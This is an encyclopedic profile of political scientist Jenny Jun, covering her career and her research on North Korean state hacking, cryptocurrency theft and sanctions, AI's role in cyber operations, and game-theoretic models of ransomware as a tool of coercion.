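# Jenny Jun: career and research on North Korean hacking, ransomware and AI

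## Education, posts and collaborators

Jenny Jun is a political scientist who studies how states, especially North Korea, use hacking and how artificial intelligence changes hacking. Since 2024 she has been an assistant professor at Georgia Tech's Sam Nunn School of International Affairs in Atlanta. She is also a nonresident fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research center in Washington. CSET lists her under its CyberAI project, which studies how AI affects hackers and defenders and how attackers can exploit AI systems.

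From 2020 to 2024, Jun was also a nonresident fellow of the Cyber Statecraft Initiative, the program on cybersecurity and foreign policy at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The Atlantic Council now calls her a former fellow, but many of her online biographies are out of date. Her author page on Lawfare, a national security law site, still lists her as a current Atlantic Council fellow and a doctoral candidate at Columbia, and The Cipher Brief still introduces her as a doctoral student.

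Jenny Jun is easy to confuse with Jennifer Jun, a satellite imagery analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, because both have worked there with the Korea specialist Victor Cha. Jennifer Jun has her own CSIS staff page, and the commentaries on North Korean missile bases and Chinese buoys are by her.

A cyber operation uses computer networks to spy on, steal from, disrupt or damage a target. Cyber coercion means using a hack, or the threat of one, to make a victim do something it would otherwise refuse to do. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment for the key. A wiper is malicious software that permanently destroys data, so the attacker can't restore it in exchange for payment.

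### Degrees and posts

The dates below come from the curriculum vitae that Jun keeps at Georgia Tech.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010–2011 | Research intern | CSIS |
| 2012 | B.S., international politics | Georgetown |
| 2013–2014 | Cybersecurity consultant | Delta Risk |
| 2014–2015 | Team leader, North Korea cyber project | CSIS |
| 2016 | M.A., international security | Georgetown |
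| 2017 | M.A., political science | Columbia |
| 2019 | M.Phil., political science | Columbia |
| 2019 | Summer associate | RAND |
| 2020–2024 | Nonresident fellow | Atlantic Council |
| 2023–2024 | Research fellow, CyberAI | CSET |
| 2024 | Ph.D., political science | Columbia |
| 2024–present | Assistant professor | Georgia Tech |
| 2024–present | Nonresident fellow, CyberAI | CSET |

Jun's first publications were about how other countries should deal with North Korea, not about computers. She published three in 2013, the year after her first degree. North Korea had carried out its third nuclear test that February. *Dealing with a Sore Lip*, for the North Korea website 38 North, was about China's supposed "recalculation" of its policy toward Pyongyang. (The title plays on a Chinese saying, long applied to the two countries, that without lips the teeth grow cold.) *Getting China to Sanction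 North Korea*, in the *Yonsei Journal of International Studies*, was her first article with Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga. Most of North Korea's trade runs through China, so sanctions that Beijing does not enforce have little effect. The third piece, for CSIS, was on the second Obama administration's diplomacy. Jun has returned to sanctions several times since, and one of her current projects is about whether they work.

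Jun moved into cybersecurity with her job at Delta Risk, a consultancy in Arlington, Virginia. In 2014 the Smith Richardson Foundation, which funds foreign policy research, gave $100,000 for a one-year CSIS study of North Korea's hackers. The grant is still the largest on her CV by some way. She led the study team while working on her master's degree at Georgetown, and over the same two years she was programming director and then president of the Sejong Society, a Korea-focused group in Washington.

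The main product was *North Korea's Cyber Operations*, a book-length report by Jun, LaFoy and Sohn. Jun dated it December 2015 in the CV she posted at Columbia in 2018, and CSET and the Atlantic Council also give 2015, but the Georgia Tech CV has 2016. The earlier date is probably right, and the team had already presented its work at CSIS in September 2015.

Jun started at Columbia in September 2016. Her 2018 CV lists the bargaining model of war first among her research interests, and the model helps explain much of her later work. In this model, war harms both sides, so in principle there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Scholars who use the model ask why states fail to reach it. One standard answer is that each side has reasons to hide or exaggerate its strength. Another is that neither side can trust the other to keep to a deal once circumstances change, which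 is known as the commitment problem. Jun had two working papers at that point, one on "phony negotiations" that delay the end of wars and one setting out a theory of cyber warfare as a fight over how fast each side can make decisions.

She later combined the two interests. The Atlantic Council describes her research as an attempt to build "a systematic logic of cyber coercion using formal models". These models use game theory. The researcher specifies who moves when, what each player knows and what each outcome is worth to them, then works out what sensible players would do. Jun also uses this method in her ransomware research. She was a teaching fellow for John Huber in Columbia's graduate game theory course in 2019 and 2020, and now teaches her own introductory game theory course at Georgia Tech.

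At Columbia she also worked as a research assistant for Jack Snyder and Tamar Mitts, and as a teaching fellow for Robert Jervis and Richard Betts, two of the best-known scholars in security studies. She and Jason Healey, a cyber conflict specialist at Columbia, organized a two-day workshop on how to research cyber conflict, supported by the Carnegie Corporation. Jun lists Snyder, Healey, Cha and the Columbia political scientist Page Fortna as her references.

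In the summer of 2019, Jun studied North Korean disinformation on social media at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military. This presumably fed into *Combating Foreign Influence Efforts on Social Media*, a 2021 RAND overview she wrote with eight co-authors. It covers how foreign governments use social media to sway people in other countries and what the United States could do about it. The subject is a sideline for Jun, since most of what she has published since 2014 is about hacking.

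When Jun testified to Congress about North Korean hacking in July 2023, she was a research fellow at CSET and a nonresident fellow at the Atlantic Council, and had not yet finished her doctorate. She began *Dr. Jenny Jun's Testimony Before the House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Indo-Pacific* by saying that her comments were her own and not those of CSET, the Atlantic Council or Columbia. She moved to Georgia Tech in 2024. *We've got a live one* (2026), an NBC News investigation of North Koreans who get remote jobs at American companies under false identities, quotes her as an assistant professor there. She described North Korea to the reporters as having "the resources of a state, but behaving like a nonstate criminal group".

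### Co-authors

Jun has written with a different group at nearly every institution. At CSIS she wrote with Scott LaFoy and Ethan Sohn, who were also studying at Georgetown. Their senior advisers were Cha, a Georgetown professor and CSIS scholar, and James Lewis, a technology policy specialist. In December 2014, before the full report, the three students published two short pieces, one on how North Korea organizes its hackers and one on the attacks it had already carried out.

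Jun's longest partnership is with Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who co-wrote the 2013 article on China, the 2021 RAND study and a 2022 paper for the Korea Economic Institute on how AI might help North Korea's hackers. Scott Harold, an Asia specialist at RAND, also co-wrote the last two.

In 2021, Jun and Nadiya Kostyuk, another political scientist who works on cyber conflict, wrote about whether governments should make ransomware victims report attacks. They also planned a longer study, which Jun's website lists as *To Defend or Deter? Intelligence Competition and Sharing Mutual Vulnerabilities in Cyberspace*. It concerns a dilemma intelligence agencies face when they find a flaw in software that both their own country and a rival depend on. An agency can have the flaw repaired, which protects both countries, or keep it secret for use in an attack, which leaves its own country exposed.

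At CSET, Jun published a report with Jessica Ji, Maggie Wu and Rebecca Gelles in November 2024 on the security risks of AI-generated code. It is the most recent publication on her CV. Her newer collaborators are Erica Lonergan, who studies escalation in cyber conflict, and Sanghyun Han, a doctoral student at Georgia Tech. Jun sits on Han's dissertation committee and three others.

### Unpublished papers

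Jun's CV lists only two peer-reviewed journal articles, the one from 2013 and a 2024 piece in *Korea Policy* on cyber cooperation between the United States and South Korea. Nearly everything else is a think tank report, an essay or a draft. Her formal work on coercion, the center of her academic research, still consists of working papers, which affects how much weight to give the theory, although other scholars have heard it at conferences since about 2018.

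One of these drafts, *Variation in Coercion: Costly Signals that also Undermine Attack Effectiveness*, is about what Jun calls the cyber commitment problem, in which an attacker who reveals enough to make a threat believable also helps the target block it. A general can parade missiles without making them easier to shoot down, but hackers who show that they are inside a power company's network also tell the company where to look. In game theory, a costly signal is an action whose drawbacks would deter a bluffer from copying it. Here the drawback is that part or all of the attack may stop working.

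How bad the problem is presumably depends on the case. A target that needs a year to replace its equipment gains much less from a warning than one that can install a fix overnight. Jun's website includes a plan for a laboratory experiment on the conditions that make the problem more or less severe. This would be a useful check, because a formal model shows only what follows from its assumptions about how people behave. But neither the experiment nor the paper with Kostyuk appears on the newer CV, so Jun may have dropped them or merged them into other work.

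Jun's draft with Lonergan, *After Attribution*, begins after a government has worked out who hacked it. The government can retaliate or hold back. The attacker then has to interpret that choice, and could see restraint as weakness or as an offer to avoid escalation. Her paper with Han, which is under review at a journal, is about how states manage their dependence on digital platforms.

### Current projects

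Two small grants from Georgia Tech pay for Jun's newest research on North Korea. The larger, $25,000 for 2025–2026, funds *Tracking North Korea's Cryptocurrency Theft for Evaluating Sanctions Effectiveness*. It comes from Hives, a program of the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), the university's applied research arm. According to GTRI's *Hives IRADs*, the institute invites early-career researchers to propose work on security problems for which no government agency has yet issued a formal requirement. Georgia Tech's *Hives Empowers Emerging Leaders to Tackle Future Challenges* gives $25,000 as the standard sum for a first year, usually spent on reading, feasibility testing and planning. The most promising projects get up to $40,000 for a second year, in the hope that the Defense Department or another agency will eventually take them over. Jun's grant is therefore seed money and should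 not be expected to produce a finished dataset.

North Korean hacking has become a much bigger subject since the grant began. NBC News put the country's record theft, from 2025, at $1.5 billion. *North Korea's $6.36B crypto heist* (Hill and Reddy, 2026) discusses a theft more than four times that size from the exchange Binance, which allegedly began when hackers sent one of the company's engineers a fake job offer.

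Figures like these don't quite show that sanctions have failed, because stolen cryptocurrency is of limited use to North Korea until someone converts it into money that can buy goods. The thieves send it through mixers, services that pool and redistribute cryptocurrency to hide where it came from, and then to brokers, many of them Chinese, who pay out in ordinary currency. Sanctions on the brokers and exchanges are meant to make this last step slower and more expensive. To judge whether they do, a researcher would want to know how much of each theft North Korea cashes out, how long that takes and how much it loses on the way, before and after each new measure.

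In October 2025, the US Treasury cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial network, from the American financial system for laundering billions in criminal money. It tied at least $37 million of that money to North Korea, about 2.5 percent of what North Korea stole in that year's record theft alone. The true share may well be higher, but on the known figures, even a severe measure against a major launderer affected only a small part of North Korea's money. Nick Carlsen, a former FBI analyst now at the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, told NBC News that Chinese networks can absorb and convert very large sums, which suggests that North Korea could switch to another broker.

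The other grant, from Georgia Tech's Ivan Allen College of Liberal Arts, provides $5,000 in 2026 for *North Korea's AI Research Landscape and Security Applications*. Jun was already moving in this direction by August 2024, when her Georgia Tech staff page listed a course called "DPRK Dual-Use Tech", on North Korean technology with both civilian and military uses.

Here too, she has earlier research to draw on. 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) surveyed AI work across the country's government, universities and companies, including work on nuclear safety and wargaming. A follow-up, 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), used co-authorship of North Korean scientific papers to trace the foreign collaborators of the country's AI researchers. These ties matter legally as well as militarily, because a UN Security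 Council resolution of November 2016 prohibits scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea.

Journal articles are a good source for this because they are public and name people and institutions. But they cover only what North Korea allows its scientists to publish, which is least likely to include work for the army or the hacking units. So the "security applications" in Jun's title will probably be the harder half of the project.

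## North Korea's hackers: the 2015 report, the 2022 AI forecast and the 2023 testimony

### The 2015 report

When CSIS began studying North Korea's hackers in 2014, the subject had no standard reference work. In *Executive Summary*, Lewis, Cha and colleagues described the existing research as scattered among strategic, technical and policy pieces. Jun, LaFoy and Sohn tried to bring it together in one book, using only public sources, in Korean and English.

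They found four problems with those sources. Disinformation is common. Writers cite one another's unverified claims until they look like established facts. Some of the people involved have reasons to exaggerate North Korea's abilities, and others have reasons to play them down. Few researchers combine technical material with sources in both Korean and English. A bilingual team can help with the last problem, but the other three affect Korean sources as much as English ones. *North Korea's Strategic Situational Awareness Capabilities* (Arterburn, 2020) later repeated the four problems as a warning to readers.

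CSIS released the book on January 26, 2016, according to Defense Daily, which probably explains the later of the two dates on Jun's CVs.

The authors treated hacking as an extension of North Korea's existing strategy. North Korea cannot match the American and South Korean militaries in a conventional war, so for decades it has looked for cheaper ways to hurt them, including commando raids, kidnappings and tunnels under the border. Hacking suits this approach because it costs little and victims often struggle to prove who did it. The authors expected small provocations in peacetime that would unsettle South Korea without starting a war the North would lose, and wartime attacks on the networks that American and South Korean commanders rely on.

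Jun's *Understanding North Korea's Cyber Strategy* (2018) gives an example of the wartime idea. Before North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong in November 2010, it jammed a South Korean artillery radar. South Korean gunners had to fire at coordinates they already had, and 35 of their 50 rounds fell into the sea. Because this was electronic jamming rather than hacking, it is evidence of how North Korean planners think but not of what their hackers could do to a military network. The 2015 authors were also careful, writing of North Korea's cyber doctrine "if one exists" in a passage quoted in FCW's *Gauging North Korea's cyber operations* (2016).

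Their policy advice started from the Sony attack of 2014, when Washington reacted slowly because it had no ready list of proportionate responses. They wanted the United States to declare in advance how it would answer attacks short of war, which they thought might deter some attacks. They also recommended sanctions on individual hackers, joint contingency plans with South Korea, and backup measures to keep critical systems running during an attack.

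The authors thought further low-level operations were more likely than a major escalation, and this has held up fairly well. They listed raising money among the uses of hacking, but their forecasts were mostly about disruption and war. According to CSIS's *Deterrence Under Pressure*, North Korea's hackers turned mainly to money after the UN sanctions of 2016, so the 2015 report came out just before the change. There had been hints, though. In the Heritage Foundation's *North Korean Cyberattacks* (2021), Bruce Klingner quotes Kim Jong Un as saying in 2013 that North Korea's cyber warriors could help it "penetrate any sanctions".

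### Who runs the hackers

The 2015 report placed most of the hackers in two organizations: the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, which ran peacetime operations, and the army's General Staff, which prepared for wartime ones. The regime formed the Bureau in about 2009 by merging several intelligence and commando units, some of which had carried out the 1968 raid on South Korea's presidential palace and the 1983 bombing in Rangoon. Jun took this as a sign that the regime sees hacking as one more kind of covert operation.

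A decade later, the best public account of the organization is the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). Eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, run the team, which took up the work of a disbanded UN panel. The report still places most of the expertise in the Reconnaissance General Bureau, with at least seven hacking groups under one of its departments. But it also describes hackers in the Ministry of State Security, and teams of IT workers under the defense ministry, the atomic energy ministry, the weapons industry and Office 39, which manages money for the leadership. These workers hold remote jobs under false identities, and some also hack. Because so many agencies use computers to earn money, the division between peacetime and wartime bodies now covers only part of the system.

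*Beyond Lazarus* (Clifford, Chavane and Vaidya, September 2026) mapped the organization again. Outsiders have long used the name "Lazarus", often loosely, for North Korean hackers. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's Lazarus Operates Through Six Distinct Cyber Clusters*, the new study splits Lazarus into TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima. The monitoring team had used the name for only the first four, all under a unit called the 110 Research Institute, and had listed Moonstone Sleet's parent organization as unconfirmed.

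Two careful studies, less than a year apart, therefore disagree about a third of the list. Some disagreement is unavoidable because researchers group attacks by their tools and targets and then have to guess which office the attackers work for, while North Korea keeps reorganizing and renaming the offices. The top level of the 2015 chart remains largely accurate, but identifying the unit that carried out a given theft requires a recent source.

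### The AI forecast

In the Korea Economic Institute's *Will Artificial Intelligence Hone North Korea's Cyber "All-Purpose Sword"?* (2022), Jun, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Harold asked whether North Korea would combine AI with hacking. They had almost no direct evidence, so they looked at what North Korea's leaders had said about technology, how the country had developed other strategic technologies, and how other countries had obtained technology they were not supposed to have. They also collected 48 technical articles that researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the country's leading school for AI, published between 2018 and 2020.

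The 2022 forecast found very limited direct evidence that North Korea was using AI in its hacking, but predicted that it would. AI could help hackers find weak points faster. It could also help defenders catch attacks run by humans, which would force North Korea to adapt. According to the forecast, the cost of AI, access to research and data, and electricity were unlikely to limit North Korea's use of AI. Shortages of skilled people and computing power were more likely to do so, although a shortage of people might also make automation more attractive.

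The authors argued that missing evidence meant little in such a secretive country. That argument is reasonable, but it made the forecast hard to disprove. The 48 articles are weak evidence on the main question because they show what a university was studying, not what the hacking units were doing.

The 2022 forecast soon proved right. In November 2023 the security company Palo Alto Networks identified a campaign in which North Koreans used tools such as ChatGPT to invent identities and apply for remote jobs, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Much more had been documented by early 2026. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes hackers who use AI to write and debug malicious code and to polish phishing emails, and IT workers who began using deepfakes more actively in the third quarter of 2025. In one job interview,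 a worker copied the live subtitles into a language model to produce answers. About 20 other companies had shown interest in the same worker that day.

North Korean hackers also use AI to pose as recruiters. Gerut (2026), in *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*, reported findings by the security company CrowdStrike about one such group. The group used AI to create fake people and video meeting rooms, based on images of real executives and offices, and then sent job seekers coding tests that contained malware.

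In November 2026, Google reported that a suspected North Korean group called MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE had broken into cryptocurrency organizations in North America and Europe, partly by abusing the victims' own AI coding assistants (summarized in Reddy, 2026, *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware*). The 2022 forecast had suggested that North Korea might one day attack its opponents' AI models or training data. The reported attacks come close to this, though the hackers seem to have wanted the assistants as a way to spread malware.

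The forecast was less accurate about bottlenecks. A country that wants to train its own models needs a lot of computing power, but most of the documented uses rely on models that someone else built and runs. That was harder to foresee in 2022, since OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of November that year. A shortage of skilled people has probably also mattered less than forecast, because a language model can make up for some of what an operator doesn't know. Both limits may still apply to North Korea's own AI development. 38 North describes IT workers who seek jobs at AI companies partly for the training, and a new Research Center 227 that seems meant to use such skills at home.

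### The 2023 testimony

In *Illicit IT*, her written testimony for the House hearing of July 27, Jun (2023) called North Korean cybercrime "a management problem, not a deterrence problem". To deter North Korea, the United States would have to threaten a punishment bad enough to make it stop, and Jun did not think any threat would do that. She proposed more modest goals. The first was to make the thefts fewer and smaller, through sanctions, indictments, seizures and closer work with allies and companies. The second was to steer the hackers away from methods that cause widespread accidental damage.

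Her example of such damage was WannaCry, a ransomware outbreak in May 2017. The malware spread by itself between computers and infected more than 300,000 machines in over 150 countries. It disrupted Britain's National Health Service, FedEx, Renault and Nissan.

Jun based her argument partly on North Korea's need for foreign money. In 2022, the country officially exported goods worth $160 million and imported goods worth $1.4 billion. The other part of her argument was that North Korea's hackers accept more risk than those of other states and will give up secrecy for speed. In 2018, hackers reportedly used a wiper to destroy 9,000 workstations and 500 servers at Banco de Chile to hide a fraudulent transfer of $10 million. In another campaign, FASTCash, they arranged fraudulent withdrawals from cash machines in 23 countries at the same time. Restraint also takes time and money, since careful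 hackers have to test their malware and choose their targets.

The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team agreed two years later, describing North Korea as "highly risk-acceptant". But its hackers have been patient in their biggest recent thefts. The best example is the theft of about $1.46 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange in Dubai, in February 2025. According to the monitoring team, the group TraderTraitor (another name for Jade Sleet) first targeted a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which supplied Bybit's wallet software, probably with a fake job offer and a coding test. The hackers then changed what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so that staff who thought they were approving a routine transfer gave the hackers control of the wallet. Jun's 2023 warning that North Korea was attacking suppliers to reach their customers has proved one of the most useful points in her testimony.

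### From stolen money to usable money

Jun illustrated the scale of the problem with the 2022 theft of about $620 million in cryptocurrency from Ronin, a network used by the online game Axie Infinity. The sum was nearly four times North Korea's official exports for the year. About $455 million, or 73 percent, went through the mixer Tornado Cash. By the time of the hearing, investigators had seized $30 million and $5.9 million, together about 6 percent of the total.

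The other 94 percent did not necessarily reach Pyongyang. Cryptocurrency prices can fall before the thieves sell, and launderers take a cut. Sometimes the hackers leave stolen coins untouched for long periods or spend them on further hacking. Nobody outside North Korea knows how much it loses in these ways. Jun was confident only that its total cybercrime proceeds, even after a heavy discount, were larger than its $160 million in exports. She warned against using the amounts stolen to estimate progress on nuclear weapons and missiles.

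A failed theft in March 2024 shows how much laundering can matter. People who were probably North Korean IT workers stole about 17,400 ether, worth $62.5 million, from Munchables, a game on the Blast blockchain. Outside services would move at most 3 ether off Blast at a time, so the thieves would have needed about 5,800 transfers. Blast's own exit had no such limit but took 14 days. The thieves cashed out $6,220 and returned the money the next day.

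These thieves seem to have been good programmers who had not planned the laundering. TraderTraitor is much better at laundering. By September 2025, seven months after the Bybit theft, the hackers had converted all of the money into ordinary currency, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. The team did not estimate how much they lost in the process.

### How the management view has fared

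Thefts have grown a great deal since Jun testified. The table's figure for early 2026, from the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, is approximate.

| Period | Cryptocurrency stolen | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
| January–September 2025 | At least $1.65 billion | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team |
| All of 2025 | $2.02 billion | CrowdStrike, in Gerut |
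| Early 2026 | About $621 million | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* |

The sources count thefts differently. The monitoring team includes only those it can attribute to North Korea with high certainty. CrowdStrike calls its 2025 figure a 51 percent rise, which implies about $1.34 billion for 2024. The table leaves out the later theft from Binance, which Hill and Reddy put at $6.36 billion, more than three times CrowdStrike's total for 2025.

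Annual totals are a poor measure of policy, however, because a single theft can dominate them. The monitoring team lists 31 thefts in 2024 and nine in the first nine months of 2025. Excluding the Bybit theft, the amount stolen in those nine months was about $186 million. So the number of thefts may have fallen while the amount stolen rose, though investigators may link more 2025 thefts to North Korea.

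Sanctions on laundering have had mixed results. The US Treasury sanctioned a wallet linked to the Ronin theft, but the hackers moved the money to new wallets and kept using Tornado Cash. In August 2022, the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash as well. Jun noted in 2023 that opponents were challenging this in court. They argued that the Treasury could not sanction Tornado Cash as property because it runs largely on software that nobody owns or can change. A federal appeals court agreed in November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, and the Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

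By then, Tornado Cash was only one of several ways the hackers laundered money. In 2023, exchanges froze about $1 million of the roughly $100 million stolen from users of Atomic Wallet. The hackers then turned to Garantex, a Russian exchange that had kept operating for more than a year under US sanctions.

Jun's view that threats would not stop the thefts looks right so far, but the measures she favored have not kept the amounts down. Her explanation of why North Korea steals may also need some revision. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team estimated that cryptocurrency thefts brought in about a third of the country's foreign currency in 2024, before laundering losses. That share was smaller than in 2023 because North Korea was earning more from arms sales and other business with Russia. The country kept stealing even though its total foreign income was probably higher than before the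 sanctions of 2016 and 2017, so financial need can't be the whole reason.

Some analysts want a tougher response. Two months after the hearing, Klingner's *North Korea's Cybercrimes Pay for Weapons Programs and Undermine Sanctions* (2023) called the hacking a strategic threat and urged the United States to do more about it with its partners and private companies. Much of that could also count as management. CSIS's *South Korea's Integrated Cyber Defense Framework* argues more directly for deterrence, warning that a government that keeps blaming North Korea for attacks but does nothing may signal that it will tolerate more of them.

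This is a fair criticism of responses that stop at public blame, and it is close to what Jun and her co-authors said in 2015 about the Sony attack. But it is hard to find a punishment that would work. Jun pointed out in 2018 that there are fewer ways to deter North Korea than other states, both online and offline. The threatened harm would have to outweigh what the regime expects to gain from hacking, and in 2025 its hackers stole about $2 billion.

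## Ransomware as a tool of coercion

Ransomware gangs make their living by coercing victims, although many scholars of cyber conflict think hacking is a poor tool for coercion. In May 2021 the gang DarkSide encrypted data at Colonial Pipeline, which supplies nearly half of the fuel on the US East Coast, and the company paid about $4.4 million. The insurer CNA paid $40 million that spring. Jun, who was studying this puzzle at Columbia, told the news site Coda Story in 2021 that hackers should be bad at coercion in theory, "and yet they're coercing the hell out of everyone".

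### The cyber commitment problem

In *The Political Economy of Ransomware*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Jun (2021) started from the cyber commitment problem, in which a believable threat also warns its target. In her example, North Korea threatened in December 2014 to attack South Korea's power plants unless it got what it wanted by Christmas. The operators locked the plants down, monitored them around the clock and ran drills, and Christmas passed without an attack on the reactors.

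The victim was Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, which runs the country's nuclear plants. The hackers had worked through Chinese internet addresses, according to CSIS's *Hidden Enablers*. The lockdown may have blocked a real attack, or the hackers may never have been able to reach the reactors. The operators did not need to know which, since extra security made sense in either case and was much cheaper than giving in.

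### Why encryption works better

Ransomware gangs avoid the problem because they attack first and make their demand later. They only have to stay hidden until they have encrypted the data. By then the victim has all the proof it needs, and fixing the flaw that let the hackers in will not restore the data.

Jun compared what follows encryption with a siege. A besieging army has to feed itself, and its commander can go home on any day. The defenders know this and may try to outlast the army. Encryption, however, keeps hurting the victim while the attacker does nothing, so waiting is a much worse plan.

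Encryption is also reversible, so a ransomware gang can offer to give everything back. A bombed building is gone for good, so a city that surrenders can save only what is still standing, which shrinks as the bombing continues. Wiper malware has the same drawback because it destroys data permanently.

The victim still has to believe the offer, and Jun considered this the scheme's most serious weakness, though less serious than people usually assume. Gangs often decrypt a few files for free to show that the key works. They could also write software that releases the key automatically on payment, and show the victim how they got in or supply a patch to signal that they don't plan to return.

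This last promise is the hardest to believe, because even a gang that keeps its word can't promise that other gangs won't attack the same victim. In *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, Galinkin (2021) argued that gangs behave more like lottery players than careful opponents, and that many victims are hit more than once.

A numerical example, which is not Jun's model, illustrates the argument. Suppose a victim will lose *L* if it never recovers its data, and expects to recover it with probability *p* if it pays. The victim gains by paying any ransom below *p* × *L*. If *L* is $10 million and *p* is 0.8, that ceiling is $8 million. Free sample decryptions raise *p* and therefore the ceiling. With a wiper, *p* is zero, so the victim gains nothing by paying. If paying also adds a 20 percent chance of a second attack that costs another $10 million, the ceiling falls to $6 million. If backups reduce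 *L* to $1 million, the original ceiling falls to $0.8 million.

### The formal model

Jun's working paper *Coercion in Cyberspace: A Formal Model of Extortion via Encryption* adapts the attacker-defender game, a standard model in which one player chooses whether to attack and the other whether to protect itself. She presented it in the University of Maryland's *Sociotechnical Cybersecurity Speaker Series* in 2023. According to the university's abstract, a defender always gives in if both sides know what is at stake and the attacker sets the right price, which is lower when the defender has backups.

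Another result is that the probability of an attack falls as the amount an attacker can extract rises. Suppose, for simplicity, that protection costs a company $100,000 and always works. If an attack would cost the company $1 million, protection is worth buying once the chance of an attack passes 10 percent. If the loss would be $2 million, the threshold drops to 5 percent. Attackers can't go far above the threshold, because all their targets would then buy protection and the attacks would no longer be profitable.

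Together, the two results seem to imply that backups, by reducing ransoms, could make attacks more frequent. The model also fits poorly with gangs' behavior since about 2016, when, Jun told Coda Story, they began moving from $300 demands on random individuals to much larger demands on chosen companies. The model could still be right about well-informed companies if many real companies underestimated the danger.

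Jun argues more broadly that the coercive value of hacking depends heavily on the tool and the situation. In *The 5×5*, an Atlantic Council panel led by Handler (2023), she complained that international relations courses often leave cyber conflict until about week 13 and then ask how different it is from everything else. She would rather teach it alongside coercion, signaling and trade. Scholars of cyber conflict, in turn, had largely ignored ransomware, Seppanen and MacColl (2025) wrote, even though the FBI carried out more than 30 operations against ransomware criminals in 2024 alone.

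Officials may not think about weapons the way Jun does in her theory. Columbia SIPA's *Bureaucracy and Cyber Coercion* (2024) describes a survey experiment inside US Cyber Command that found little evidence that technical differences between cyber and conventional weapons systematically shaped views of their coercive use. Jun's theory is about what makes a victim comply, so this finding doesn't refute it. But whether a government ever tries political ransomware may depend as much on who advises it as on the properties of encryption.

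### Ransoms other than money

Jun's main prediction, which she made repeatedly in the summer of 2021, is that states will use ransomware to demand political concessions rather than money. The prediction appeared that July in a Politico essay, *Could Ransomware Become a Geopolitical Weapon? Game Theory Says Yes*. In an interview with The Washington Times, she listed sanctions relief, prisoner releases and even control of territory as possible demands. She told Coda Story to expect states to use ransomware as a bargaining tool within five to 10 years, with Iran and North Korea more likely to benefit than Russia.

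Jun's model for such a bargain was Iran's seizure of a South Korean tanker in January 2021. Iran demanded $7 billion that South Korean banks had frozen under US sanctions. By Jun's account, South Korea unfroze $1 billion in exchange for the crew and later paid $100,000 for the ship. The Washington Times reported her as saying that Iran had won the release of nearly $7 billion. That can't be right, since about $6 billion was still in South Korea in 2023, when it went to Qatar as part of a prisoner exchange between Iran and the United States. Iran got much less than it demanded, so the tanker is a weaker precedent than it looks.

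In her June 2021 essay for the specialist service NK Pro, *How North Korea's cyber power can undermine US sanctions enforcement*, Jun raised the possibility that cryptocurrency exchanges and regulators might ignore North Korea's illegal business for fear of becoming its next target. North Korea would not have to encrypt anything or even make a demand.

Jun answered two objections to her prediction. One is that a government has more to lose than a company by giving in, because other states will remember. She replied that attackers can allow for this by asking for less or offering something in return. The other is that a state can't hide as well as a gang and so risks retaliation. She pointed to attacks that states had launched anyway, including Russian hackers' release of the NotPetya malware in 2017 and the shutdown of part of Ukraine's power grid. The Barbary pirates of North Africa did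 not hide who they were, and European states paid them for decades because it was cheaper than war.

The reply about retaliation is stronger for some countries than for others. Jun told Coda Story that if Russia encrypted an important American target and made serious political demands, the United States would encrypt targets in Russia. Iran and North Korea have less to lose. Her examples also show only that states are willing to attack. To get a concession, a state has to tell the victim what it wants, which usually reveals its identity.

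A bigger difficulty is that Jun's technical solutions work best when the demand is for money. Software can check that a bitcoin payment has arrived and then release a key, but it can't check whether South Korea has stopped enforcing sanctions. A government that promises to relax enforcement can also change its mind once it has its data back, which gives the attacker a reason to distrust the victim. Prisoner releases and one-time transfers of frozen money avoid much of this because they are quick, visible and hard to reverse. Demands for territory or long-term policy changes look much less promising.

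In *Taking Data Hostage*, a Stanford thesis on the same question, Kato (2022) reached a similar conclusion using a separate game-theoretic model and studies of two well-known criminal attacks. Kato agreed with Jun that ransomware makes an attacker more credible, but found that the need to reassure the target would probably limit states' use of ransomware against each other to narrow cases.

### The cases so far

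North Korea had already used different tools in 2014 to try to coerce Sony Pictures into dropping *The Interview*, a comedy about a plot to kill Kim Jong Un. Hackers stole and destroyed the company's data and threatened cinemas. After the big chains pulled out, Sony canceled the Christmas release on December 17. Within a week it changed course and released the film online and in a limited number of cinemas.

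Scholars disagree about whether the Sony hack counts as successful coercion. Some argue that it succeeded because the hackers did serious damage, threw Sony's leadership into turmoil, and led the company to make expensive decisions to avoid more harm. But the film still came out, with a great deal of publicity, and it is hard to separate the effect of the hacking from that of the threats against cinemas. The case matters less to Jun's theory than it might seem, because the hackers had nothing to give back, since they could not restore the computers they had wiped or make leaked emails private again.

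States have since used what looks like ransomware mainly to make money or cause damage. The WannaCry attackers demanded $300 per computer. NotPetya encrypted systems in Ukraine and elsewhere, and Jun told Coda Story that its makers were not really interested in getting anything in return. She thought the same was probably true of Pay2Key, which Iran used against Israel from 2020.

Two cases from 2022 come closer to her prediction. In January the Cyber Partisans, activists opposed to the Belarusian government, encrypted systems at the state railway. They offered the decryption keys in exchange for the release of 50 political prisoners and an end to the Russian military presence in Belarus. This was almost exactly the bargain Jun described, but the attackers were not a state and the government did not accept.

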